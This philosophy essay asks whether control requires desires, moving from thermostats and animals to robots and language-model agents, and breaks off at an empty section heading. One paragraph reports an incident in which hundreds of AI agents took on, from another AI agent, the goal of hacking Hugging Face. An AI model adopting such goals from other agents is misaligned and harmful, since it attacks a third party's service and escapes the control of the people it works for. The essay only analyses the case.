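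Finally, on some theories wanting involves feeling, such as pleasure at the thought of getting a thing or distress at the thought of losing it. Galen Strawson imagined weather watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who care about the weather but have no disposition to do anything about it. If he is right that they have desires, a creature can have desires and control nothing. Control without desire, in this sense, also seems possible, since a driver who keeps her car in its lane for an hour while thinking about something else needn't feel anything about the lane.

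### McCarthy's case for the thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) wrote that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascriptions are easiest to justify for things as simple as thermostats and most useful for things whose workings are largely unknown.

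John McCarthy described a thermostat that leaves the heat as it is within a two-degree range around its setting. He ascribed to it three beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about other things, such as whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He conceded that nobody needs the three beliefs to understand a thermostat, and said that he ascribed them partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

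*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives rules for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should change sensibly with observation, and the machine should, as far as possible, do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than are needed to explain its behaviour, which is why we ascribe none to a stone. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, yet it is hard to say what a car's goals would be, so complexity is not the test for ascribing mental qualities.

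These rules justify ascribing beliefs to the thermostat better than they justify ascribing a goal. McCarthy says that an ascription has to distinguish a machine's present state from other states it might be in, or from the states of other machines. The three beliefs do this because each corresponds to a different temperature reading, but the goal is the same at every temperature. He also mentions a slightly richer description, in which the thermostat has a belief about what the temperature should be. That belief changes when somebody turns the dial, and it explains why two thermostats that both read 18 degrees behave differently if one is set to 16 and the other to 20. But the belief amounts to a set-point. McCarthy has shown that one may call a set-point a goal, which is all the thin reading requires, but this has no bearing on the thick reading.

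McCarthy also describes a fault in his own heating. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered which of the thermostats was mistaken. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve had stuck. "Tried" and "couldn't" are useful words here because they point the plumber to the valve rather than the thermostat. Until the plumber replaced the valve, the family turned everything off, let the whole house cool and then warmed both floors together. McCarthy remarks that the heating system was physically capable of doing this too, even if it lacked the knowledge or the will.

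### What a thermostat ought to want

Dennett also used the thermostat, but more warily. He was willing to allow it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but then withdrew most of this. The same device, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its states concern heat. At most it wants some unspecified thing to have more of some unspecified quality. He then imagined giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear to hear complaints, and the ability to buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else, and makes it more natural to say that its beliefs and desires are about the warmth of this room.

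Dennett also worried that his account would attribute beliefs and desires to a lectern. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Dennett excluded it because attributing this belief and desire to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already know that the lectern will stay put, and we choose the belief and desire to fit.

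The lectern example raises a difficulty for the 1984 definition of control. If we can find out what A wants only by seeing what A brings about, saying that A can bring about whatever it wants is uninformative. The definition needs wants that can go unsatisfied. When the heater is too weak for the coldest night, we can say that the thermostat falls short because the dial records the target separately from the result. Dennett could instead infer the target from what the thermostat does on milder nights, which also works but is less direct than reading the dial.

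Dennett's rule for the intentional stance is that a system wants whatever it should want, given its biological needs and the best ways of meeting them. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes and criticises this rule. A thermostat has no biological needs. We might use the householder's needs instead, but if she has set the dial to 12 by mistake, the room will settle at about 12 degrees whatever she needs, so we should predict the temperature from the dial setting.

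The rule also has trouble with people. Stich describes a man with an allergy to chocolate who knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives, but who buys a chocolate bar and eats it anyway. Another man dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in Nevada looking for a spider to add to his collection. Both men plainly want these things, though it is hard to believe that they ought to.

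Dennett could treat such cases as breakdowns of the intentional stance, or he could allow for systems that are less than ideally rational. He had doubts about the second option and compared it to adding a rule to chess that lets players make up to k illegal moves. Stich thinks the second option is clearly better, but he doubts that anyone knows what a general theory of what creatures ought to want would look like. It is unclear, for example, whether a frog should want to father as many offspring as possible.

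Stich's other objection matters more for control. Dennett admitted that if some people turned out to be organic puppets under the remote control of Martians, we would have to reconsider whether they were believers or moral agents. Stich asks why, since the puppets' behaviour would be as predictable from the intentional stance as before, and by that standard they would still have beliefs and desires. He concludes that the ordinary notion of belief depends on what goes on inside the head.

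Suppose that one of these puppets drives to Leeds. On the intentional stance, it wants to go to Leeds, and the car goes wherever it wants, so by the 1984 definition the puppet controls the car. Most people would say that the Martian controls it. All the puppet's behaviour fits a desire to get to Leeds, but nothing in the puppet selects that destination. A definition of control that mentions wants therefore seems to require them to be working parts of the controller, which Dennett's own theory of wants doesn't guarantee. But a thermostat's dial setting is a working part too, so this requirement hardly helps to exclude the thermostat.

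### Many ways to get food

Bennett agrees with Dennett about a great deal, but not about the thermostat. Someone who can explain each of an animal's movements chemically needs a reason to talk about its wants as well. Bennett prefers to say that such talk is justified when it groups together episodes that no single mechanical explanation covers, which he calls the *unity condition*. Another answer is that we are free to look at things however we like, which also allows talk of a thermostat's wants and, as Bennett puts it, "makes some people's blood boil".

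He describes a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. The same kind of stimulus always produces the same kind of movement, so saying the creature wants food adds nothing.

A fox, by contrast, leaps at a rustle under the snow, tips over a bin that smells of chicken, and follows gulls to a dead seal. The sights, sounds and smells have little in common, nor do the movements, but each time the fox could do something to get food, and did it. We can therefore predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we don't know how it will do so.

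Bennett allows for error, since the rustle is sometimes only a dead leaf. The fox's surroundings need only seem to the fox like ones in which it could get food, and its movements need only be of a kind that would probably get food in such surroundings. Both descriptions mention getting food, and Bennett argues that nothing simpler could replace that notion without losing the pattern.

The living-room thermostat has no such pattern. The rule that links its switch to the temperature reading covers everything it does. An open window and a cold night both affect it only by lowering the reading, and if the heater breaks, it does nothing different. The bacterium is a little better, since it has several kinds of receptor and can steer towards several chemicals. But the receptors feed a common signal, and the bacterium can respond only by tumbling more or less often, so it is much closer to the sea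 creature than to the fox.

McCarthy points out that the beliefs he ascribes to thermostats stay the same whether a thermostat uses electronics or a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. He could reply that these beliefs may therefore capture a pattern that no single mechanical explanation covers. But a plain description of what thermostats are for, closing a switch when it gets cold, covers all of them equally well. And Bennett was asking about variety in what one animal does, not in how different thermostats are built.

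A harder case for Bennett would be a single mechanism behind all the fox's hunting and scavenging. Physiologists have found nerve cells that, when stimulated, make a mouse eat even if it has just fed. If a similar hunger signal drives everything the fox does to get food, then in one sense its behavior has a single mechanical explanation. But the fox surely still wants food, and the signal is probably part of its wanting. Bennett's condition survives if it is about stimuli and movements, as most of his examples suggest, and not about the mechanism that connects them.

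Bennett adds that a system can meet the condition to a greater or lesser degree, whether it is an animal or an artefact. Dennett's improved thermostat, which listens to complaints and buys its own fuel, would meet it quite well.

This is the most promising middle reading, and it gives Dennett a weaker claim that may well be true. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller that must hold its target against many different disturbances generally needs many different responses. If the disturbances include stuck valves, empty fuel tanks and open windows, those responses will have little in common except that each serves the target. So a controller that copes with a wide enough range of disturbances will tend to meet Bennett's condition, and it is natural to say that it wants what it keeps bringing about. It doesn't follow that every controller wants something, because a thermostat in a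 well-built house with a good heater faces only one kind of disturbance and needs only one kind of response.

### Many kinds of desire-like state

In *The Mind as a Control System* (1993), Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, treated a mind as a very complicated control system and asked what kinds of state such a system could contain. Even a simple thermostat has two that can vary separately. One follows the temperature of the room, and Sloman calls it belief-like. The other is the setting, which he calls desire-like because it makes the heater change the temperature instead of following it. He didn't conclude that thermostats have beliefs and desires as people do. A system with more parts can have more kinds of state, and a thermostat is too simple for most of the distinctions we draw between our own states.

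A woman driving to her sister's house illustrates the variety:

| State | What it does | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the middle of the lane | Adjusts the wheel every moment | A bend, an overtaking lorry |
| Meaning to arrive by six | Selects the route and the speed | A telephone call from her sister |
| Disliking motorways | Makes some routes less attractive | Perhaps years of easy journeys |
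| Being in a bad mood | Makes her quicker to sound the horn | A sandwich |

All four affect what she does, and at least the first three affect where the car goes. But they are very different. Her aim of arriving by six can compete with her dislike of motorways, and she can think about which matters more. Keeping to the middle of the lane hardly enters into such comparisons. Her mood inclines her towards certain actions but has no particular target. Whether the second is a desire has a clear answer, the third probably is one, and people would disagree about the other two.

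The thermostat's setting most resembles the first of these, which may explain why the dispute about it has been so hard to settle. Defenders of the thermostat rightly notice that part of a person's control of her car works in much the same way, while their opponents rightly notice that the thermostat has nothing that works like the rest. The phrase "something like desires" leaves open which resemblance counts. If Dennett's condition requires a state like the first, the thermostat meets it, but if it requires one that can compete with other aims and give way to them, the thermostat fails, as does any device with only one aim.

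Control and desire don't increase together, so it doesn't help to say that both come in degrees. A laboratory incubator may hold its temperature to within a tenth of a degree, much more precisely than a household thermostat, but its setting is no more like a desire. A three-year-old has many desires but poor control of a tricycle.

### Parts that care

Dennett long held that one can explain a mind by dividing it into ever simpler parts until the simplest are so stupid that a machine could replace them. But late in his career, according to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, he suggested in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that genuine minds need parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring and agency. A nerve cell is a living thing that has to keep itself going, while a transistor has nothing at stake in what a computer does.

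Dennett took the idea from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who looked for the simplest case of a system with a purpose of its own. In Deacon's account, two processes that would each soon exhaust themselves alone limit each other, and so help each other last. More elaborate purposes develop from simple cases like this. This starting point matters because if all caring required parts that care, those parts would need caring parts of their own, and so on forever. The most basic parts must therefore not care, and the requirement can apply only to the more complex kinds of wanting.

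*Desire homuncularism* develops the idea by comparing a stereotypical company with a volunteer club. The company keeps pursuing profit when it replaces an employee. The club's goals come from what its members want, so they shift as members join or leave. According to the abstract, real minds are more like the club, and the club's goals are harder to fake. Somebody might satisfy the company's goal by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to fool each club member about something different.

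The second argument seems to support a weaker conclusion. A warm hand on the sensor will fool one thermostat. Three thermostats in different rooms are harder to fool if the heater follows the majority, yet none of them cares about anything. The club may likewise be hard to fool because it makes many separate checks, whether or not its members care. The first argument is more persuasive about minds, but it counts against the claim that a controller must have parts that care. A club whose aims change whenever somebody joins will probably be worse than the company at keeping anything in a chosen state.

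The late view also ranks simple systems differently than Bennett's condition does. A bacterium keeps itself alive by its own activity, so it is a fair candidate for one of the simpler forms of caring, although it has few ways of getting food. The improved thermostat with its eye and ear has many ways of keeping a room warm, but it has nothing at stake in whether the room is warm. We can't tell from the 1984 wording which of them is more like a creature with desires, if that depends on whether being "like" a desire is about flexibility or about having something at stake.

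If Dennett had added the new requirement to his definition of control, only living things, and perhaps machines made of parts with something at stake, would control anything. The definition would still exclude the past and nature, but it would also exclude every thermostat, governor and autopilot. There is little sign that he wanted this. Two years after the book, he described a controller as an agent "of sorts" that needs feedback about the process it controls, a description that doesn't require its parts to care about anything.

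## Accounts of control that leave desires out

A device can get feedback about a process without having a stake in it, and one sense of "control" doesn't even require feedback. In this sense, which Dennett attributed to Skinner in *Elbow Room*, A controls B if and only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B.

In this sense the sun controls a young sunflower, which turns to follow it across the sky, and this doesn't require the sun to want anything. Control can also run both ways. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, which in turn controls the thermostat's switch.

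Skinner's wording implies that someone does the controlling. In *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 15*, a book excerpt from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he writes that if behaviour depends on a variable we can control, we have a means of controlling the behaviour. This fits a botanist who moves a lamp around a greenhouse better than it fits the sun. But in another excerpt from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he applies the idea to self-control. A man controls himself as he would control anyone else, perhaps by putting the biscuits on a high shelf, and variables outside him must eventually explain why he did so. The botanist's behaviour would need the same kind of explanation, so control ultimately amounts to one thing depending on another, as in Dennett's version.

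The definition does not distinguish success from failure. A heater depends on the temperature reading just as reliably when its thermostat is wired backwards. By this definition, a sunflower that always turned away from the sun would be as much under the sun's control as one that always turned towards it.

Powers's experiments with four cursors raise another difficulty, because the definition doesn't pick out the cursor that the subject was holding steady. Her one handle moved all four cursors, but it had almost no correlation with that one. With disturbances of the size in the made-up readings given earlier, it would have a correlation of about −0.6 with a cursor she was ignoring. Judged by correlation, she controls the wrong cursor. We could instead ask what would happen if the handle moved and the disturbances stayed the same, but by that test she controls all four equally.

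### Fields within fields

Babcock and McShea adopt the Skinnerian sense and build a theory of agency on it. They hold that a goal-directed thing sits inside something larger, which they call a field, and that the field directs it. In an embryo, for example, chemical gradients stretch across many cells and guide a straying cell back on course. The cell's genes help make the chemicals, but they contain no information about where in the embryo this particular cell should go.

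Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle. Once it has its ball of dung, it must get away from the pile before another beetle steals the ball. It travels in a straight line over stones and through grass, guided by polarised light in the sky. Babcock and McShea argue that nothing inside the beetle could do this alone. A memorised series of steps would fail the first time something knocked the beetle sideways, and a built-in map would fail whenever the ground didn't match it. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

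The experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but the light doesn't determine the beetle's direction, since two beetles can leave the same pile in different directions under the same sky. Each beetle seems to keep to its own line by using a stored "celestial snapshot", which Babcock and McShea mention when they describe the beetle's brain. In the terms used for the thermostat, the light provides feedback and the snapshot acts as a set-point. A thermostat also fails without its sensor, but few people would conclude from this that the room controls the thermostat.

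For Babcock and McShea, a system has agency when the field and the thing it directs are both inside the system. They describe a woman who swims out from a beach to escape children's noise. A large pattern of activity in her brain, which corresponds to wanting quiet, directs a smaller motor centre, which directs her muscles. Her wants control her movements, but they are only one of many kinds of internal field. A bacterium controls its flagella, the threads that propel it, without any wants.

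On this account, a bacterium climbing a food gradient is partly under the gradient's control. Without a gradient, its runs and tumbles take it nowhere in particular, and Babcock and McShea draw the odd conclusion that it then has more agency. They say the same of a beetle that cannot see the sky, and compare both to a person living beyond the reach of any law. They admit that the bacterium will starve. In their view, agency, like many other biological properties, is best in moderate amounts.

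That answers the objection that more agency ought to be better for an organism, but it doesn't show that the aimless bacterium has more control. After a tumble it sets off in a random direction, and that direction doesn't reliably reflect any state inside it. The bacterium is like Babcock and McShea's dice-thrower, who has no control over the numbers. Babcock and McShea seem to assume that the organism gains whatever control its surroundings lose. But when the gradient disappears, the bacterium may not gain the control the gradient had over its direction of travel.

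Suppose a bacterium in a food gradient swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when they happen to go towards the food and 1 second when they go away from it. After one run of each kind, it is 10 micrometres closer to the food. Without a gradient, both runs last a second and it ends up where it started. The bacterium has the same internal machinery in both cases, but the machinery steers it only when there is a gradient. The aimless path depends less on the surroundings, so Babcock and McShea do measure independence, but a coin's tosses are independent of their surroundings in much the same way.

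They also allow agency in things that are not alive. A hurricane forms when warm, wet air rises from a tropical ocean and begins to rotate. The rotation later creates pressure differences that form an eye and an eye wall. Because the larger rotation directs the eye, and both belong to the hurricane, the hurricane has some agency. It has less than a beetle, since agency generally increases with the number of levels inside a system.

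Counting levels might have the strange result of ranking a fast river above a bacterium, because the river contains eddies within eddies and the large ones drive the small ones. Babcock and McShea call the link between levels and agency heuristic, and say that many levels don't guarantee much agency. Nothing that happens in the river or the hurricane would count as a mistake, even if the hurricane's eye formed off-centre.

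Dennett could accept that the sun and the hurricane control things in Skinner's sense, because he requires desires only for a stronger kind of control, in which A can bring B into a chosen state.

### Guidance

Philosophers of action, by contrast, ask about control because they want to know what separates a person's actions from things that merely happen to her. Donald Davidson proposed in 1963 that the difference lies in the causes. On his view, someone flips a switch intentionally only if she has a favourable attitude to something, such as lighting the room, and a belief that flipping the switch will achieve it, and these cause her movement.

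Davidson raised a difficulty for his own account with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip fails. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he hasn't let go intentionally. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that such cases trouble us because the agent has lost control. If so, a desire can cause the desired event without giving the person control over it.

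Harry Frankfurt, in "The Problem of Action" (1978), proposed looking at a movement while it is happening instead of at what came before it. In the passages that Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when adjustments are available to make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. The second condition resembles the one Nagel used to exclude the ball in the bowl.

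Purposive behaviour need not be action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when someone switches on a lamp. A mechanism in her guides these changes, but she doesn't. When she reaches for the lamp herself, she is guiding her arm. In Frankfurt's view, when a person acts, the working of the mechanism is itself her guidance, so he doesn't suppose that she guides her arm by operating a second mechanism from inside.

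An agent can also guide something without actually correcting it. Frankfurt imagines a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene if necessary.

But "if necessary" has to mean necessary for something. If the driver would let the car drift towards a ditch, he isn't guiding it along the road, however good his brakes are. So guidance needs a target, and his presumably comes from what he wants. The pupils also have a target, roughly a suitable amount of light on the retina, but it doesn't come from anything the person wants.

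Frankfurt also argued that action can't depend on abilities that only people have. There is a difference between a spider that walks across its web and one that somebody drags across it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of lecture notes, reconstructs his reasoning as follows:

1. Spiders both act and have things merely happen to them.
2. The difference is the same in people.
3. Spiders have no intentions.
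4. So intentions do not explain the difference in spiders.
5. So they do not explain it in people either.

According to the lecture, the second step is the easiest to doubt, since people may act in ways that spiders can't. The third is also uncertain, because some jumping spiders approach dangerous prey by a long detour, which looks like planning. The argument's main limitation for the question of desires is that it concerns intentions, and a hungry spider might want food without forming a plan to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the movements of a walking spider's legs as having a purpose for the spider, which is close to saying that the spider wants to be somewhere else.

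*Mind and Reality Lecture 11* also points out that the web guides the spider, much as a road guides a driver. Frankfurt therefore needs to say when guidance belongs to the agent. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, looks to empirical psychology for an answer. Guidance could also count as a person's own when it serves her desires, but Frankfurt does not define it that way. Di Nucci accepts that desires and intentions matter to agency and may be among the causes of what people do. He denies only that control requires a psychological state with the right content as its cause.

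### Success across circumstances

*The contours of control*, by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, gives the account nearest to Dennett's. It begins with a baseball player, Frankie, who intends to hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings wildly, and hits one. The result matches his intention perfectly, but he had hardly any control over it, because he could not do it again if the ball came in an inch higher.

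Shepherd therefore measures control by repeated success. Let J be an agent, I an intention of J's, and L a level of match between what J intends and what J does. Take a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances, in all of which J has the intention I and tries to carry it out. The degree of J's control, D, is

D = (cases in which the match reaches L) / (all cases in the set).

A case counts towards the numerator only if the intention helps to cause the matching behaviour. Without this condition, a king who orders the sun to set would score a perfect 1. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. His darts hit it 11 times, land within an inch of it 46 times, and land within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a match we require.

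Bill possesses control in this sense. To exercise it on a particular throw, he must meet three further conditions. What he does must match his intention to at least the degree in question, fall within his normal range for circumstances of that kind, and result from causes that are normally responsible for his successes. Frankie's home run fails the second condition because it is outside his normal range. Davidson's climber fails the third because nerves are not what normally makes him let go of a rope.

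The score depends heavily on which circumstances the set includes. Nic, a basketball player, makes 91 per cent of his free throws. With the match at stake and the crowd screaming, he tries as hard as he can and misses, as he has done before under pressure. Shepherd calls control in the presence of conflicting desires and fears "hot", and control without them "cold". Nic has much more cold control than hot. Wanting the shot more would not have helped him, and might have made things worse.

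In one way this supports Dennett, since the definition refers to an intention, which Shepherd chose as the clearest example of a motivational state. A motivational state must represent some event or state of affairs and be able to help bring it about in the normal way. Desires qualify, and perhaps so do urges and beliefs about what one ought to do. A father who gets up at three to feed the baby may have no desire to do so in the ordinary sense, but he would still control the bottle.

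But Shepherd is asking what *agents* do when they exercise control. He holds that an agent must be able to control something, which doesn't imply that everything that controls something is an agent. His definition includes a motivational state because it is a definition of control by agents.

Shepherd's measure also works without an intention. We can replace "J has the intention I and tries to carry it out" with "the dial is set to 20 degrees", and count the nights on which the living room stays between 19 and 21. In the model given earlier, the heater can keep the room in this range unless it is colder than 21 below zero outside. If 3 winter nights in 100 are so cold for so long that the room falls below 19, the thermostat scores 0.97. Over a set of mild nights it scores 1. We can also ask whether the room is warm because the heater is working normally or because somebody has left the oven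 on. The arithmetic and the test for normal causes stay the same when a dial setting replaces an intention. Shepherd also offers a version in which a goal replaces the intention, although the agent must still try to achieve it.

### The ship and the termites

Dennett often compared the mind to a termite colony. Each termite does its own work and responds to its neighbours, and together they build elaborate mounds although none of them has a plan of one. In the same way, he argued, many separate processes in the brain produce orderly behaviour, and the inner "I" that seems to direct them is a useful fiction.

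In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) accepts that many systems work like this but argues that people don't work only this way. Her model is a ship that steers by a map. The crew take sightings and read instruments, and the ship's computer uses this information to plot the ship's position. The computer compares the position with the destination, works out a course and issues an order. The crew carry out the order and take new sightings, and the cycle repeats. The crew could be automata that obey orders without understanding them, because the map brings the information together and the computer derives its orders from the map.

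Ismael distinguishes both the ship and the colony from a third arrangement, which she finds in some of Dennett's writing. In it, information comes together and something like deliberation takes place, but the results affect only what the system says about itself. It is as if the captain announced over the loudspeaker that the ship was making for Lisbon while the crew steered by other means. The ship might be said to have a stated aim, but that aim plays no part in controlling it. Ismael adds that Dennett elsewhere gives the inner narrative a real function, and even calls the machinery behind it a control centre.

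The colony shows that regulation doesn't need a central controller. If someone makes a hole in the mound, nearby termites respond to the change in the air and plug it, and no termite has to want the mound whole. The ship is also flexible. According to Ismael, the advantage of a map is that it lets a system respond to the same immediate stimulus differently as its situation changes. A crew that sees a particular lighthouse may need to turn to port on the way to Lisbon but to starboard on the way to Cork. Someone can redirect the whole ship by changing its destination, whereas a colony has no single setting that would make it build something else.

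A map alone doesn't determine where the ship goes. In Sloman's terms, the map is belief-like and the destination is desire-like. Ismael is mainly concerned with the map, so she gives no argument that a destination must be a desire in any richer sense. She does argue that a system can have attitudes of its own without a controlling intelligence inside it, as a supreme court can hold an opinion that belongs to the court and not to any one judge. If she is right, Dennett can say that the ship wants to reach Lisbon even if nobody aboard does. But he can't attribute a desire to the termite colony on the same grounds, because nothing combines the termites' separate responses into a single attitude.

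### What each account requires

| Account | Does the outcome depend on the controller? | Feedback | Target | Motivational state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and McShea | Yes | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Frankfurt's guidance | Yes, if something interferes | Required, though it need not lead to a correction | Required | Not required as a cause |
| *The contours of control* | Yes, through the intention | Not required | Required | Required |
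| Ismael's ship | Yes | Required | Required | A destination is enough |

The requirements can't be ordered so that each includes the one before. A dart can't be corrected once it has left the hand, so Frankfurt's guidance ends there, as does the kind of control that Dennett later attributed to a drone pilot, but by Shepherd's measure Bill has some control over where the dart lands. The beetle's polarised light, by contrast, provides feedback but has no target of its own, and it counts as a controller only in Skinner's sense.

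The last three accounts all include a target, so they can distinguish success from failure. Only Shepherd's also requires a motivational state, though the thermostat can be scored on his scale without one.

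## What the definitions say of machines and artificial agents

A thermostat has so few parts that one can stretch most of these accounts to include it or to leave it out. A robot in a simulated building is a better test, because its designer can add one part at a time. The building has six rooms:

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

Doors join each room to its neighbours to the north, south, east and west. At each step the robot goes through one of these doors or stays where it is. Now and then a random shove sends it into a neighbouring room. The robot's position is the controlled system, the shoves are disturbances, and the robot's program is the candidate controller.

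### Three robots

The first robot has one fixed goal, room 6. Its program is a table with an action for each room: east from 1, 2, 4 and 5, south from 3, and stay in 6. This table is a *policy*, the researchers' term for a rule that gives an action for each state. If a shove moves the robot from 6 to 3, the robot returns to 6 at the next step.

The second robot has a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal as well as the present state:

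action = π(state, goal)

The robot's table has 36 entries, one for each combination of six rooms and six possible goals. If a user types "2", the robot goes to room 2 from wherever it is, and returns there after every shove until the user types something else.

The third robot forms subgoals. It also has to reach room 6, but locked doors block the way in, and the key is in another room. A planner in its program consults a map, picks a room and passes the choice to a copy of the second robot's program. When the key is in room 1, the planner picks room 1 first, then room 6 once the robot has the key. If the key is moved to room 3, the planner picks room 3 first. In this building, the first robot would keep walking into a locked door forever.

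Ashby reserved the word "controller" for whatever chooses the target. By his definition, the first robot is a regulator with no controller. The second regulates for its user, who controls where it ends up. In the third, the planner controls which room the robot visits next, but the robot as a whole is still a regulator because nothing in it chose room 6.

On the thin reading of Dennett's definition, all three robots want to be somewhere and can get there. The first meets the definition only if it doesn't matter that it could never want to be in a different room, which is the same problem the sealed thermostat raised. On a thick reading, which requires feeling or learning from reward, none of the robots has desires, so none controls its position. The second robot's user does control that robot's position, since she has desires on either reading and the robot goes wherever she wants.

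In the Skinnerian sense, where control is reliable dependence, each robot's program controls its position. In the third building, the key also controls the robot's position, because moving the key changes the robot's route. The key has no effect on the first robot. In this sense, a robot that responds to more of its surroundings is controlled by more things.

| Definition | Fixed goal | Goal as input | Own subgoals |
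|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Regulator without a controller | Regulator; its user is the controller | Planner controls the subgoals; the whole robot regulates |
| Dennett, thin | Controls its position, if one possible want is enough | Controls its position | Controls its position |
| Dennett, thick | Does not control it | Does not, but its user does | Does not control it |
| Skinner | Program controls position | Program and user both do | Program and key both do |

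### Reward, values and policy

Designers often let a program learn its policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for entering room 6, which ends the run, and each step of delay discounts that reward by a factor of 0.9. The *value* of a room is the discounted reward the robot can expect from there. Rooms 3 and 5 have a value of 1, rooms 2 and 4 have 0.9, and room 1 has 0.81. A robot that has learned these values can reach room 6 by moving to rooms with higher values.

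The robot's target could be set by the reward signal, the learned values or the policy. A developer can find out which by changing each one and watching where the robot goes. Suppose she switches off learning and then moves the reward to room 4. The robot still goes to room 6, so the reward no longer sets its target. She can redirect the robot by editing its stored values if it uses them to choose each step, but if it keeps only a policy, she must rewrite the moves. If she leaves learning on, the robot will eventually head for room 4, provided it sometimes tries something new.

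Who the controller is depends on these differences. While the robot is still learning, the developer can send it to a new room by moving the reward, though only after a delay. Once learning has stopped, she has chosen its destination much as a marksman chooses a target, except that the robot corrects its own course. If the policy takes a goal as input, the user becomes the controller. If the robot selects its own final goals, the robot itself is the best candidate for controller, at least on a thin reading.

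The developer may also have chosen something different from what she thinks she chose. Suppose she wanted the robot to go to room 6, which was the only room with a green lamp during training. A robot that learned to go to the lamp would have behaved the same in training as one that learned to go to room 6. If somebody then moves the lamp to room 1, the first robot will go there instead.

### Instructions and plans

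A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes an action, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model uses to write its next action. The agent's target could lie in what training has inclined the model to do, in its instructions, or in a plan it has written for itself.

Suppose a woman asks such an agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The company that runs it has told it to use only two airlines, and its training has made it reluctant to pay without confirmation. It writes a plan to compare prices, ask her and then pay. If someone deletes a line of the plan, the agent may well write it again, because the request is still there. If the woman changes "Lisbon" to "Cork", the whole plan changes, but the agent is still reluctant to pay without confirmation. The plan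 is like the third robot's subgoals, and the request is like the number typed into the second robot.

*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (Sileno, 2024), an essay on norms in computing, distinguishes *code-driven* systems, which do exactly what their instructions specify, from *code-guided* ones, which weigh their instructions against other directives that may override them completely. The second robot is code-driven. If the travel agent can refuse to pay, it is code-guided, and its user has less control over it than the second robot's user has over the robot. Sileno also separates control systems, whose goals come from design or selection, from agents, which generate their own. By that test, the third robot is an agent with respect to keys and a control system with respect to room 6.

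*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the phrase "an old reflex" for the objection that software cannot have goals because the goal belongs solely to the human operator. It reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that this goal came from another AI agent, not from a user or developer. This makes it hard to say that the goal belonged to an operator, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted to hack the site in any rich sense, since the second robot also adopts whatever goal another program types in. Ashby would call the agent that supplied the goal the controller, to the extent that the others carried it out. Dennett would first ask whether that agent wanted the site hacked.

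### Testing for goals

Several researchers have tried to replace such judgements with calculations. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's intentional stance. It describes a system as a *device* by giving its outputs for each input, and as an *agent* by giving a function that the system optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence, to calculate the probability that the system is one or the other from its behaviour alone. The paper illustrates this with the movements of an object in a small grid.

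A much simplified version works for the first robot. Suppose that "device" and "agent" start out equally likely. A device could have any table, and five actions in each of six rooms give 5⁶ = 15,625 tables. The robot's table therefore has a chance of 1 in 15,625 if it is a device. An agent has one of the six rooms as its goal and always takes a shortest route. Four tables do this for room 6, because two directions are equally good from room 1 and two from room 2. If the robot is an agent, its table has a chance of 1/6 × 1/4, or 1 in 24. After seeing every move, an observer should favour "agent" by about 651 to 1.

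Yet the first robot is itself a table. The calculation shows that a goal summarizes the table more briefly than a list of its moves does, but it does not show whether anything in the robot represents that goal.

The thermostat does worse on the same test. If it registers only "too cold" and "too hot" and can only turn the heater on or off, there are four possible tables. These match four simple goals: staying within the range, staying out of it, being as warm as possible and being as cool as possible. Each table has a 1 in 4 chance under either description, so the odds remain even. Describing a system by its goals has no advantage when the system has so few ways to behave, which is close to what Bennett said about thermostats.

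In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test under which an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If an engineer swaps a robot's controls so that "east" takes it west, a robot with a finished table keeps that table and fails the test. But training would have produced a different table for the swapped controls, so a robot that is still learning passes. The two tests give different results for the same finished table because one measures how well a goal summarises the moves and the other checks whether the moves would change to keep serving that goal.

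### Experiments on language models

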